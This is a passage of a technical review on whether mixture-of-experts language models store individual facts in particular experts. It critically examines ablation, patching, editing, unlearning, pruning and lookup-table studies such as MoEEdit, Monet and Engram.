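| Occupation and gender | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

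On capitals, Qwen1.5-MoE lost about 43% of its score and OLMoE lost 24%, but OLMoE lost a larger share than Qwen1.5-MoE on the other relations in the table. The paper's abstract gives OLMoE's loss on capitals as 76%, which is apparently the share of the score that remained.

Li and colleagues conclude that geographic knowledge depends on a few core experts. Their best evidence is that blocking the top ten experts in Qwen1.5-MoE reduced its recall of capitals, but this barely affected its recall of national languages, which are just as geographic. In OLMoE, blocking did more damage to predictions of first letters and of the usual gender of an occupation than to predictions of capitals. The top experts evidently matter for many kinds of prediction, not only facts about the world. The study's tables don't show the effect of blocking ten randomly chosen experts, so it's unclear how much of the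 damage blocking any ten would have caused.

Removing ten experts affected Mixtral the least in most cases, even though ten is 4% of its total, compared with 1% or less in the other two models. If Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense model, as Li and colleagues also suspect, the remaining experts could easily take over from the removed ones.

All of these tests concern whole relations. Expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE ranked first for both capitals and birthplaces and second for languages. This resembles the construction of Nandakumar and colleagues, who gave each relation its own expert, except that here relations share an expert. Blocking expert 59 lowered the score for capitals only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68. The addressing claim predicts that a model can lose Ireland's capital and keep Portugal's, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

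The same study tested what leads the model to expert 59. Suppressing one attention head in layer 19 reduced the router's average weight on its top four experts by 54% and the ranking score by 29%. Forcing the model to use expert 59 brought the score back to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss. The router evidently depends on information from attention, so recall can fail even when the relevant experts are intact.

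### Masking neurons in OLMoE and a dense relative

*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to compare OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. The researchers masked the most important parts of each model in checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They then measured how much less often, on average, the right answer was among the model's top ten.

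| Parts masked | OLMoE | OLMo-7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that MoE models spread their knowledge more widely, which makes them harder to damage. The effects are large, but the models differ in much more than their experts. OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens and OLMo on 2.5 trillion, and OLMoE's training text contained more code and mathematics. OLMoE also has 16 layers, while OLMo has 32. Any of these differences could affect how much a model depends on a few parts.

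The comparison of neurons may also overstate OLMoE's robustness. OLMoE has about 1,050,000 feed-forward neurons, of which one in eight is active for a given token, while all of OLMo's roughly 350,000 are active. Masking a neuron in OLMoE matters only if the router selects its expert, so many of the masked neurons may have had no part in a given answer. The result for attention heads is stronger evidence of robustness, because ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total but only 1% of OLMo's, and OLMoE still lost less.

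The relations are also a poor sample of factual knowledge. The study uses the same 12 as Li and colleagues and classifies only two of them as factual, capitals and national languages. Three are about words, such as antonyms and first letters. Four, including the likely birthplace of a person with a given name, test for social bias. An average over all 12 therefore reflects simple associations more than facts.

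Wang and colleagues also report that OLMoE settles early on a stable core of important neurons. Late in training, the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints had an overlap of 44%, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. In OLMo, the overlap had fallen to 5% by the end. But a 44% overlap still means that about 39% of the top neurons changed from one checkpoint to the next. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that neurons in MoE models kept changing in importance throughout pretraining, even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The two studies therefore agree more than their summaries suggest, because OLMoE's core is stable only in comparison with OLMo's.

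### The same question in many languages

The closest test of the addressing claim uses a common weakness of language models, which may recall a fact in one language but not in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, reasoned that the experts probably needed for an answer are those active when a model answers a question correctly in one language but inactive when it answers the same question incorrectly in another.

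They took 783 questions from three datasets, with each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages. One question asks which species people usually associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). They put these questions to GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Both models use 8 of 128 routed experts per token in each MoE layer. For each model, they dropped the questions it got right in every language or wrong in every language, because they couldn't compare right and wrong answers to the same question. That left 482 questions for GLM and 419 for Qwen.

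For each question and language, the researchers averaged the router's weight for every expert over all tokens of the question and the response. An expert could stand out in these averages simply because it handles questions in general, or a particular language. They therefore applied three filters:

- They ignored the first and last few layers, which mostly process the surface form of a language.
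- They excluded experts that were among the most heavily weighted 1% for more than 5% of a dataset's questions. This removed about 5% of all experts.
- They subtracted each expert's average weight for the language, so that an expert for Bengali would not stand out in every Bengali question.

They then used the Mann–Whitney U test, a rank test, to find experts with higher weights in the languages where the model was right. At their 5% threshold, roughly 200 of the 4,500 or so experts in the remaining layers would pass by chance. To limit these false positives, they also required the median weights for right and wrong answers to differ by at least 0.01 in GLM and 0.005 in Qwen. These differences are substantial, since an expert's average weight is about 0.008. If more than 25 experts passed for one question, they kept the 25 with the strongest results.

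Finally, they deactivated all the experts identified for a question and asked the question again in every language. Deactivation gives an expert the lowest router score in its layer, so the router picks the next-best expert instead and the model still runs eight experts per layer.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in the model | 5,760 | 6,144 |
| Questions with identified experts | 381 | 325 |
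| Experts deactivated per question, on average | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost with another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost with random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Questions the model could no longer answer in any language | 69 | 38 |

Deactivating the experts identified for a question, about 0.3% of the total, removed close to half of GLM's right answers and over a third of Qwen's. Deactivating another question's experts did little more damage than deactivating random ones, so the identified experts weren't just ones the model needed for every question. In the prehistory dataset, GLM lost 47.5% of its right answers when a question's own experts were deactivated and 8.0% when another question's were. The separate figures for each dataset suggest that the researchers paired questions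 within datasets. If so, even experts for a neighboring topic were mostly unnecessary.

Bandarkar and colleagues report that most of the experts identified for a question were unique to it, but this can hardly be true for GLM across all three datasets. The method made about 7,800 selections from about 4,500 experts, so the average expert was selected for nearly two questions. A fact seems to depend on a combination of experts, each of which also contributes to other facts. The identified experts were spread over many layers, with a slight concentration in the later-middle layers of GLM and no such trend in Qwen.

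### Needing an expert and storing a fact in it

These results are the best evidence so far that individual facts depend on small sets of experts, at least for some questions. They are weaker evidence that the experts store the facts, because, as Bandarkar and colleagues say, the method doesn't establish whether an expert holds a fact or performs some other step in retrieving it.

They averaged routing over the response as well as the question, so some of the identified experts may be ones the model uses to write the right answer rather than to recall it. The model writes "*Homo habilis*" only when it is right, and routers respond to tokens and, in later layers, to the token about to come. Deactivating these experts could then prevent the model from writing a name it had already recalled. Ignoring the last few layers and comparing languages with different scripts should reduce this problem,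 but recording routing only for the tokens before the answer would avoid most of it.

The control groups also don't account for how active the experts were. The identified experts were selected partly because the model used them when it answered the question correctly. Random experts, or those identified for another question, may have been barely active, so deactivating them would change little whether or not the identified experts stored anything. A stricter control would deactivate experts that were as active on the same question as the identified ones, but equally active whether the model was right or wrong. Without it, the difference between 48% and 7% probably overstates how specific the identified experts are to the fact.

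Well-known facts are a larger problem for the addressing claim. The method can't be used on a fact the model recalls in every language, and deactivating experts was markedly less effective for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. The researchers suspect that such knowledge is more robust, perhaps because the model can reach it in several ways. If so, the facts that seem to have an address are mainly those the model barely knows.

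The method works only if the router doesn't always send a fact to the same experts, because it looks for experts that the router selects in some languages and misses in others. Rewording a question within one language has a similar effect to translating it. Bandarkar and colleagues used another model to help write ten English paraphrases of each of 250 questions. GLM got 76 of these questions right in some wordings and wrong in others, and Qwen did so for 125. Deactivating the experts identified from paraphrases removed 34.5% of GLM's right answers and 18.2% of Qwen's, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% for experts identified from translations. The statistical test had less data for paraphrases, with only 11 versions of each question, which may explain part of the difference.

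Forcing the model to use the identified experts should correct its wrong answers if those experts contain the facts and the router merely fails to select them. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried raising the experts' router scores in all languages, and it didn't help. They suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when recall fails. This would also explain why forcing an expert on worked better for Li and colleagues. Their model normally answered correctly, and they had suppressed only one attention head, so most of the earlier information was still there. The failure shows that sending tokens to the right experts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the facts were elsewhere.

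In both models, 3% to 4% of wrong answers became right after experts were deactivated, somewhat more than the 1% to 2% that changed between ordinary runs. Bandarkar and colleagues take this to mean that a model with some experts deactivated sometimes reaches the right answer by a different path. They argue that the same must happen with answers that were right all along, so deactivation underestimates how many experts took part in recall. The gains are weak evidence for this, because deactivating random experts produced about as many. If the argument is correct, it helps the location claim more than the addressing claim. An expert that the model can do without may still hold a copy of the fact, but the fact then doesn't depend on any single small set of experts.

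Activation patching has a related limitation. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* that restoring a fact by patching a whole MoE block doesn't necessarily trace it to one expert.

Duplicate facts probably explain only a limited amount of this redundancy. Copies take up space, so a model with many of them would recall less than its size suggests. But released MoE models recall about as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters. Either dense models duplicate facts to a similar extent, or the alternative routes in MoE models mostly lead to the same stored information.

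## Whether a fact can be restored, edited or removed through particular experts

Deactivating an expert can show that a model depends on it to answer a question, but not that the expert stores the answer. Researchers have therefore also restored an expert's normal output in a damaged run, edited experts to make the model give a new answer, and permanently removed experts to see what knowledge is lost.

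### Restoring an answer from an intact run

Lu and colleagues used activation patching to test single experts. One of their prompts is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The right answer is "Virginia", and they compare it with one wrong answer, "Milan". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The researchers measure the model's preference as

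$$\Delta=\ell(\text{Virginia})-\ell(\text{Milan})$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. A difference of 1 means that the model considers Virginia about 2.7 times as likely as Milan.

As in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, they add noise to the vectors for "Virginia State Route 33", which blurs the subject and lowers $\Delta$. They then keep the noise but replace the output of one MoE layer at the last token, "in", with its output from an intact run. The recovery is

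$$\text{Rescue}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 in the intact run, 0.5 with noise and 1.4 after patching. The rescue is 0.9, or about 16% of the 5.5 lost to noise.

A layer's output combines several experts, so patching all of it can't show which of them mattered. To isolate expert $e$, Lu and colleagues calculate its contribution $c_e$, which is how much the layer's output changes when they leave that expert out and keep the other experts' weights fixed. They then add

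$$\delta_e=c_e(\text{intact})-c_e(\text{noised})$$

to the layer's output in the noised run. This returns one expert's contribution to normal and leaves the others as they were. To see whether the expert is special, they compare it with a set $R$ of other experts that were active in the same layer for the same prompt:

$$\text{Specificity}=\text{Rescue}(e)-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\text{Rescue}(r)$$

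An expert with a high rescue and a specificity of zero is just one of several equally useful experts.

The team collected 256 facts for each of two models. They used 128 to choose a layer and an expert, and the other 128 to test the choice. Without this split, a search over so many experts could pick one that looked good only by chance. An expert had to be active for at least 64 of the first 128 facts to qualify.

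### One expert in Qwen3 and a pair in Mixtral

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the search picked expert 69 in layer 44. On the test facts, patching the whole layer gave an average rescue of 0.90, and patching expert 69 alone gave 0.46, or 51% of the whole-layer rescue. Other active experts averaged about 0.06. Expert 69 still had an advantage, though a smaller one, over the expert closest to it in router weight when the researchers scaled both contributions to the same size. Its contribution also depended on the fact, since the rescue disappeared when they inserted the contribution recorded for a different fact.

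The effect is small, though. The noise lowered $\Delta$ by about 5.7 on average, so patching the layer recovered only 16% of the loss and patching the expert 8%. Patching expert 69 made the right answer more probable in 67% of cases, but never made it the most probable answer.

Expert 69 is also unlikely to be the specific storage place for any single fact. It was active for 116 of the 128 test facts, even though the router picks only 8 of 128 experts per token. The selection rule favored such widely used experts. Expert 69 helped most with facts about places, such as where someone worked, and on average had no advantage for genres or sports positions, but each of these averages covers only five to seven facts.

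Expert 69's position suggests that it acts late in recall. Layer 44 is near the end of the 48-layer model, and the patch applies to the last token of the prompt. In Meng and colleagues' account of dense models, attention has already brought the fact to that token from the subject's name. Expert 69 may then help turn the retrieved information into a place name. Lu and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify where knowledge is stored. In the Virginia example, the model may not need to recall anything, because the answer is in the name of the road.

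In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts per token, the search picked expert 6 in layer 19, the one expert that recurred across facts. It did worse than the other active expert, with a specificity of −0.18. The two active experts together gave a rescue of 0.46, the same as the whole layer, but this is almost guaranteed because the layer's output is their sum. The active pair beat random pairs by 0.30, partly because many random pairs included experts that were inactive in both runs and so changed nothing. It still beat other pairs drawn from experts active in either run by 0.18, so the router's combination of experts mattered in Mixtral.

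One possible explanation is that a layer with 128 experts can give each a narrower role than a layer with 8. Comparing these two models can't test this, because Qwen3 and Mixtral also differ in their training text, tokenizer, training method and number of active experts. The tested facts also differ, because the team kept only those that each model knew well enough and could answer in one token. Any of these differences could have produced the result. A much better test would be to patch a series of models trained on the same text with different numbers of experts, like the series Nakamura and colleagues trained.

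### Writing a new fact into the experts

If experts work as key-value memories, changing their values should change what the model recalls. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted an editing method for dense models to test this on a large scale. One test edit changes a model's answer about who owns Bing Videos from Microsoft to Google.

They first look for a layer output $v$ that would lead the model to answer "Google". At this stage they adjust only the output and leave all weights alone. They then change the last matrix of each expert, which holds its values, so that the layer produces $v$ when the model reads the prompt. If $W_n$ is that matrix for expert $n$, they choose the changes $D_n$ that minimize

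$$\sum_{i\in\text{edits}}\Big\|\sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n+D_n)k_{i,n}-v_i\Big\|^2+\sum_{i\in\text{other facts}}\Big\|\sum_n g_{i,n}D_nk_{i,n}\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_n\|D_n\|^2$$

Here $g_{i,n}$ is the router's weight for expert $n$ on prompt $i$, and $k_{i,n}$ is the vector of key matches inside that expert. The first term pushes the model toward the new answers, the second penalizes any effect on other facts, and the third keeps the changes small.

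The formula also determines how much each expert contributes to an edit. For a single edit, and leaving aside the second term, expert $n$'s share of the change is proportional to $g_n^2\|k_n\|^2$. With router weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and key vectors of equal length, the first expert supplies 88% of the change and the second 12%. Inactive experts don't change. The edit therefore changes the experts to which the router already sends the prompt, whether or not they held the old fact.

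### Keeping the router stable

Editing experts in one layer can change which experts process a token in later layers, even if the token has nothing to do with the edit. This happens because the edited layer passes on slightly different vectors, which the routers in later layers use to choose experts.

To prevent this, Gu and colleagues record which key vectors each expert produces on 100,000 samples and allow changes only in directions that those vectors hardly use. In a simplified example, if the samples activated only 900 of an expert's 1,000 hidden units, an edit could change only the values of the other 100. The expert's output on the samples then stays almost the same, and so do the inputs to later routers. This restriction makes the second term of the formula unnecessary. Solving for all the experts at once would require enormous matrices, so the team updates them one at a time, in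 repeated passes.

The 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B changed experts in layers 3 to 7. The table compares the results with those of methods developed for dense models.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred after rewording | Neighboring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% |
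| AdaLoRA | 51.9% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| UnKE | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% |
| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |

A neighboring fact might be that Microsoft also owns Mojang Studios. MoEEdit barely damaged such facts, while UnKE, the next most successful method, left fewer than half of them correct. The first two columns use a lenient standard, since an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would say something else. On a second dataset, where the new answer had to be the model's top choice, accuracy rose from 41% to 84%, and to 78% for reworded questions.

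Routing also stayed much more stable with MoEEdit than with the other methods. Gu and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of experts chosen both before and after editing by the number chosen at either time. MoEEdit scored 87% to 90%, so the router replaced about one expert in every two selections of eight. The other methods scored 16% to 54%, which corresponds to replacing roughly two to six of the eight. The restriction on directions explains only part of this stability, because MoEEdit still scored about 73% without it. The comparison leaves out MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the dense-model methods most similar to MoEEdit, so it doesn't show how much designing an editor for experts helps.

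Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* and got slightly lower figures for MoEEdit on Qwen3, with 98% of edits successful and 87% after rewording. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, the figures were 93% and 79%. They also developed an editor that restricts changes to a limited set of patterns shared by the experts' weights, which was up to six times faster and succeeded on 97% of its edits to Qwen3.

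Edits to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b depended much more on the prompt's wording than edits to Qwen3 did. MoEEdit succeeded on 96% of the original prompts but only 44% of the reworded ones. The rewording may have led the router to choose experts that the edit hadn't changed. But Gu and colleagues edited one layer of this model, compared with five in Qwen3, which could also explain the difference. Comparing the experts active for the original and reworded prompts would help to show whether routing was the cause.

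Successful editing shows that experts can hold a fact in a form the model can use, but not that they held the old fact, since a strong enough edit could override information stored elsewhere. For example, in the two studies of Qwen3, edits succeeded in layers 3 to 7, while patching identified layer 44. These results are compatible, since the early layers may process the subject and the late ones prepare the answer. But edits to dense models also succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, so a successful edit is only weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

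### Unlearning through one expert

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as information useful for building weapons, while keeping the rest. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that unlearning methods for dense models work poorly in MoE models. In one test on Qwen1.5-MoE, unlearning hazardous knowledge also cut the score on MMLU, a general exam, from 60% to 34%. As training went on, the router increasingly sent the targeted text to other experts. The model appeared to forget, but the training missed much of its effect on the original experts and damaged unrelated ones instead.

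Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained only the expert with the highest average router weight on the targeted text, and added a loss term that kept the router using it. This left the MMLU score at 50% for about the same amount of forgetting. They also tried training a randomly chosen expert, with an unlearning method that teaches the model to produce misleading internal vectors for the targeted text. The table shows accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to lose.

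| Model and knowledge | Before | After training the top expert | After training a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, hazardous knowledge | 41.9% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, hazardous knowledge | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, well-known people | 42.4% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, well-known people | 53.8% | 1.3% | 11.8% |

Training the top expert worked better than training a random one in three of the four cases. But training a random expert still removed at least half of the recall about people, and it worked slightly better on hazardous knowledge in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The random expert is unlikely to have held so much of the targeted knowledge. More probably, an expert trained to produce misleading vectors can disrupt recall wherever the facts are stored. Unlearning through one expert is therefore poor evidence that the expert stored the lost facts.

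Forcing the router to use the original experts again is a better test of what those experts still contain. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this restored some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge after ordinary unlearning. It restored much less when they limited how much the router could change and let training alter all the experts. They argue that targeted knowledge survives in other experts that were originally active, so changing just one leaves it recoverable. This supports the location claim, because access to particular experts restored the knowledge, but it counts against the strongest version of the addressing claim, in which one expert would be enough.

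### A model with 262,144 experts per layer

Experts in most models have mixed roles, which makes it hard to remove one subject cleanly. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this mixing by training models with 262,144 very small experts in each layer.

Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so Monet builds them from interchangeable halves. In the simpler of its two designs, each layer has 512 first matrices $U_i$ and 512 second matrices $V_j$. Leaving out constant terms, expert $(i,j)$ computes

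$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,f(U_ix)$$

Each of the 512 first matrices can combine with each of the 512 second matrices, which gives 262,144 experts. With a width of 2,048 and a hidden size of 16, these matrices hold about 34 million parameters per layer, compared with 17 billion if every expert had its own pair. Doubling the number of first and second matrices quadruples the number of experts but only doubles the parameters, so parameters grow with the square root of the number of experts. They grow in the same way in the other design, which joins left and right halves of experts.

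Having so many experts didn't raise Monet's average benchmark score above that of a dense model of similar size. The better of the two Monet designs, with 1.4 billion parameters, averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, while a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text averaged 48.4%. Most of these benchmarks don't isolate recall, but the result fits the earlier evidence that capacity depends on total parameters.

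To find the experts for a subject, Park and colleagues compared the router's probabilities across 14 groups of MMLU questions. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router gave it at least twice the probability on that subject as on any other. They then removed the experts for one subject at a time, on average about 2% of all experts.

| Subject | Score before | Score after removal | Change | Average change in other subjects |
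|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.5% | 35.8% | −4.7 | −0.4 |
| Business | 47.5% | 42.9% | −4.6 | −0.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.6% | 24.1% | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| Computer science | 28.3% | 27.3% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Economics | 31.3% | 28.9% | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Engineering | 33.8% | 29.7% | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| Health | 38.5% | 35.3% | −3.2 | 0.0 |
| History | 39.3% | 37.2% | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Law | 32.1% | 31.3% | −0.8 | −0.2 |
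| Mathematics | 25.3% | 22.2% | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Philosophy | 37.9% | 36.4% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Physics | 31.3% | 30.1% | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Psychology | 39.9% | 37.3% | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| Other | 37.2% | 36.9% | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Monet separates subjects better than an ordinary MoE model does. Removing a subject's experts from Monet always hurt that subject more than it hurt the others on average. The mean loss was 2.7 points in the targeted subject and 0.2 elsewhere. Removing each subject's most active experts from OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, did much more widespread damage, with mean losses of 4.9 points in the targeted subject and 2.2 elsewhere.

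However, these losses are hard to interpret as lost knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model started only about 10 points above that on average. In mathematics, it was already at the level of guessing and still lost 3.1 points. The engineering group has only 145 questions, so its loss is six answers. In biology, where the model started further above guessing, it kept about 70% of that advantage.

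### Separation by subject and separation by fact

A model could use different experts for biology and history without giving each fact its own experts. One Monet expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. Removing the chemical formula expert could lower chemistry scores because the model can no longer process formulas properly, even if every fact about the compounds remains. Monet's subject tests also don't show whether a model can lose one fact and keep a similar one, which the addressing claim predicts it can. The experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues came closer to testing this.

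Monet's experts separated programming languages most cleanly, far more so than academic subjects. In a version of the model trained on code, removing the Python experts cut the share of Python problems it solved from 31.6% to 1.1%, while its scores in five other languages fell by about 1 point on average. In one example, the model answered a Python problem with something closer to C. It had apparently lost the ability to write in Python, which is more a matter of form than of facts.

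Monet's construction also weakens any conclusion about where information is stored, because each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts. Removing one expert blocks that pairing of halves, but both halves remain available through other experts. The experiment can therefore show that the model relies on a pairing for a subject, but not that any weights serve only that subject.

### What pruning removes

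Pruning permanently removes parts of a model, usually to save memory. The results of heavy pruning don't show damage to recall before damage to reasoning, though they should if experts mainly store facts.

Some experts matter for reasons that have little to do with facts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when three experts were removed from the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 8.7 to 59.9, and the model repeated itself and could no longer reason. Removing three experts from the last layer left perplexity at 8.7. The model has more than 6,000 experts, so the three early ones can't hold most of its knowledge and must do something that the rest of the model depends on.

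Removing many experts can have a similar effect. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model cut from 256 experts per layer to 64. On programming problems, the model started repeating itself word for word in its reasoning and continued until it ran out of tokens.

Zhou and colleagues report knowledge and reasoning scores side by side. They used either GSM8K or MBPP, a set of programming problems, to decide what to keep in a pruned model.

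| Test | Full model | Pruned using GSM8K | Pruned using MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general exam) | 82.5% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 87.3% | 63.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 97.4% | 33.0% | 39.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 91.8% | 21.2% | 61.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.1% | 10.1% | 11.6% |

Pruning lowered scores on hard mathematics far more than on MMLU, the test in the table with the most factual questions. Even the model pruned using arithmetic problems lost two-thirds of its score on MATH. But the difference may again come partly from the format, since an MMLU answer is a single letter and a MATH answer is a long solution. Format may also have affected the GPQA scores. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. Scores near 10% suggest that the pruned models often failed to give a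 usable answer. The table therefore doesn't show that the removed weights specialized in reasoning.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) separates factual errors from this kind of breakdown. It compares ways of choosing which experts to keep when converting an MoE model into a dense one. Keeping a diverse set led to factual errors in 4.2% of answers, compared with 8.1% when keeping the most frequently used experts. Scores with the diverse set were also 24 points higher in the humanities, 11 in the social sciences and 6 in science and mathematics. This fits the view that the choice of experts matters most for factual knowledge, but all the models did poorly at mathematical reasoning, which left less room for a difference there.

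A low rate of factual errors can also be misleading. A model built from random weights made factual errors in only 2.6% of its answers, because most of its output was too incoherent to contain a factual claim. Short closed-book questions, such as those in TriviaQA, would avoid much of this problem. Pruning a model in small steps, and testing it after each step on these questions and on equally short reasoning problems, would show more clearly whether it loses facts before it loses the ability to reason.

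## Replacing some experts with lookup tables

If experts serve partly as a memory, a lookup table should be able to do some of their work with less computation. An expert multiplies its input by two or three matrices, while a table only returns the row at a given address. Researchers can therefore remove some experts, use the freed parameters for a table, and see which abilities change.

### From experts to tables

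An expert with a hidden size of one is hardly a network, since it has only a single key and a single value. Monet's experts have a hidden size of 16, and *Mixture of a Million Experts*, a 2024 paper, uses even smaller ones.

A memory layer stores single vectors, called values, in place of expert networks, and each value has a learned key. The layer computes a query from the token's vector, finds the keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values. A feed-forward block uses the same key-value formula, as *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) points out, but a memory layer can hold over a million values because it uses only a few of them for each token.

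Finding those few is the hard part, since comparing the query with a million keys takes as much computation as running a very large feed-forward block. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this problem by building every key from two halves. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are half-keys from two separate sets, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the halves of the query, the key that combines them has the score

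$$s_{ij}=q_1\cdot a_i+q_2\cdot b_j$$

Two sets of 1,000 half-keys combine into a million keys, but the layer computes only 2,000 half-scores. To find the best 32 keys, it keeps the best 32 half-keys from each set and checks their 1,024 combinations. This always finds the right keys, because if a key used a half-key outside the best 32, swapping in any of those 32 would raise its score, so at least 32 other keys would score higher. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) kept this method for larger memories because the keys change throughout training, and an ordinary search index would need constant rebuilding.

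Other designs need no search because the input tokens determine which entries to look up. *Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (Wang, 2025) gives rough figures for how much of each kind of memory a model uses per token.

| Design | Entry | What selects the entry | Share used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts | Feed-forward network | Router, using the token's vector | About 1 in 100 |
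| Memory layer | One vector | Learned keys, using the token's vector | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Token-indexed table | One vector | The tokens themselves | As little as 1 in 100,000 |

A token's vector contains information from the preceding text, but a table indexed by single tokens uses only the token's identity, so it returns the same entries for "bank" in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Wang gives this as one reason why a model with such tables does worse than an MoE model of similar size.

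### How Engram looks up a phrase

Peking University and the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced Engram in January 2026. It looks up short phrases in a table and uses the context to set how much of the result to use. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram as a complement to experts. Damai Dai, a coauthor, also worked on the knowledge-neuron and DeepSeekMoE papers.

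At each token, Engram looks up the phrases formed by the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. There are too many possible phrases to give each one its own row, so a hash function (a fixed formula that turns a phrase into a row number) assigns many phrases to each row. To distinguish phrases that share a row, Engram uses eight tables for two-token phrases and eight for three-token phrases, each with a different hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table are very unlikely to share a row in all eight.

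Engram joins the 16 fetched rows into one vector $e$ and compares it with the token's current vector $h$:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot\overline{W_Ke}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=\alpha\,W_Ve$$

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the width, and the bars mean that Engram scales both vectors to a standard length. The function $\sigma$ turns the match score into a number between 0 and 1, called the gate. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, which lets most of the fetched vector through, while a score of −3 gives a gate of 0.05, which suppresses nearly all of it. After a small step that mixes in results from neighboring tokens, Engram adds the output to the token's vector. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the end of names and fixed phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

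The context therefore affects how strongly the model uses an entry, but not which entry it fetches. After "The capital of Ireland", Engram fetches rows for "of Ireland" and "capital of Ireland" (treating each word as one token), and those rows could help the model predict "Dublin". But after "Ireland's seat of government is the city of", it fetches rows for "city of" and "the city of", which are the same for every country. The table can add information about Ireland only at the start of the sentence, where the name appears, and the rest of the model has to select the relevant property and carry it to the end. Engram therefore doesn't provide the stable address for a fact that the addressing claim describes, only a stable address for a phrase.

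Fixed addresses also let the computer work out which rows it will need as soon as it has the text, so it can keep the table in ordinary memory and fetch rows ahead of time. Adding a table with 100 billion parameters this way slowed text generation by no more than 2.8%.

### Dividing a fixed budget

To find out how much of the experts' work a table can do, Cheng and colleagues held both total and active parameters constant. They called the difference between the two the sparse budget, and gave a share $\rho$ of it to experts and the rest to Engram:

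$$P_{\text{experts}}=\rho\,(P_{\text{total}}-P_{\text{active}}),\qquad P_{\text{table}}=(1-\rho)\,(P_{\text{total}}-P_{\text{active}})$$

The experiment used models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion total parameters, a tenth of them active. At both sizes, the loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when experts had 75% to 80% of the sparse budget and the table had the rest. In the larger model, that split reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which lowered perplexity by about 1.4%. Models with only about 40% of the budget in experts did as well as those with no table. At the smaller size, this meant cutting the number of experts from 106 to 46.

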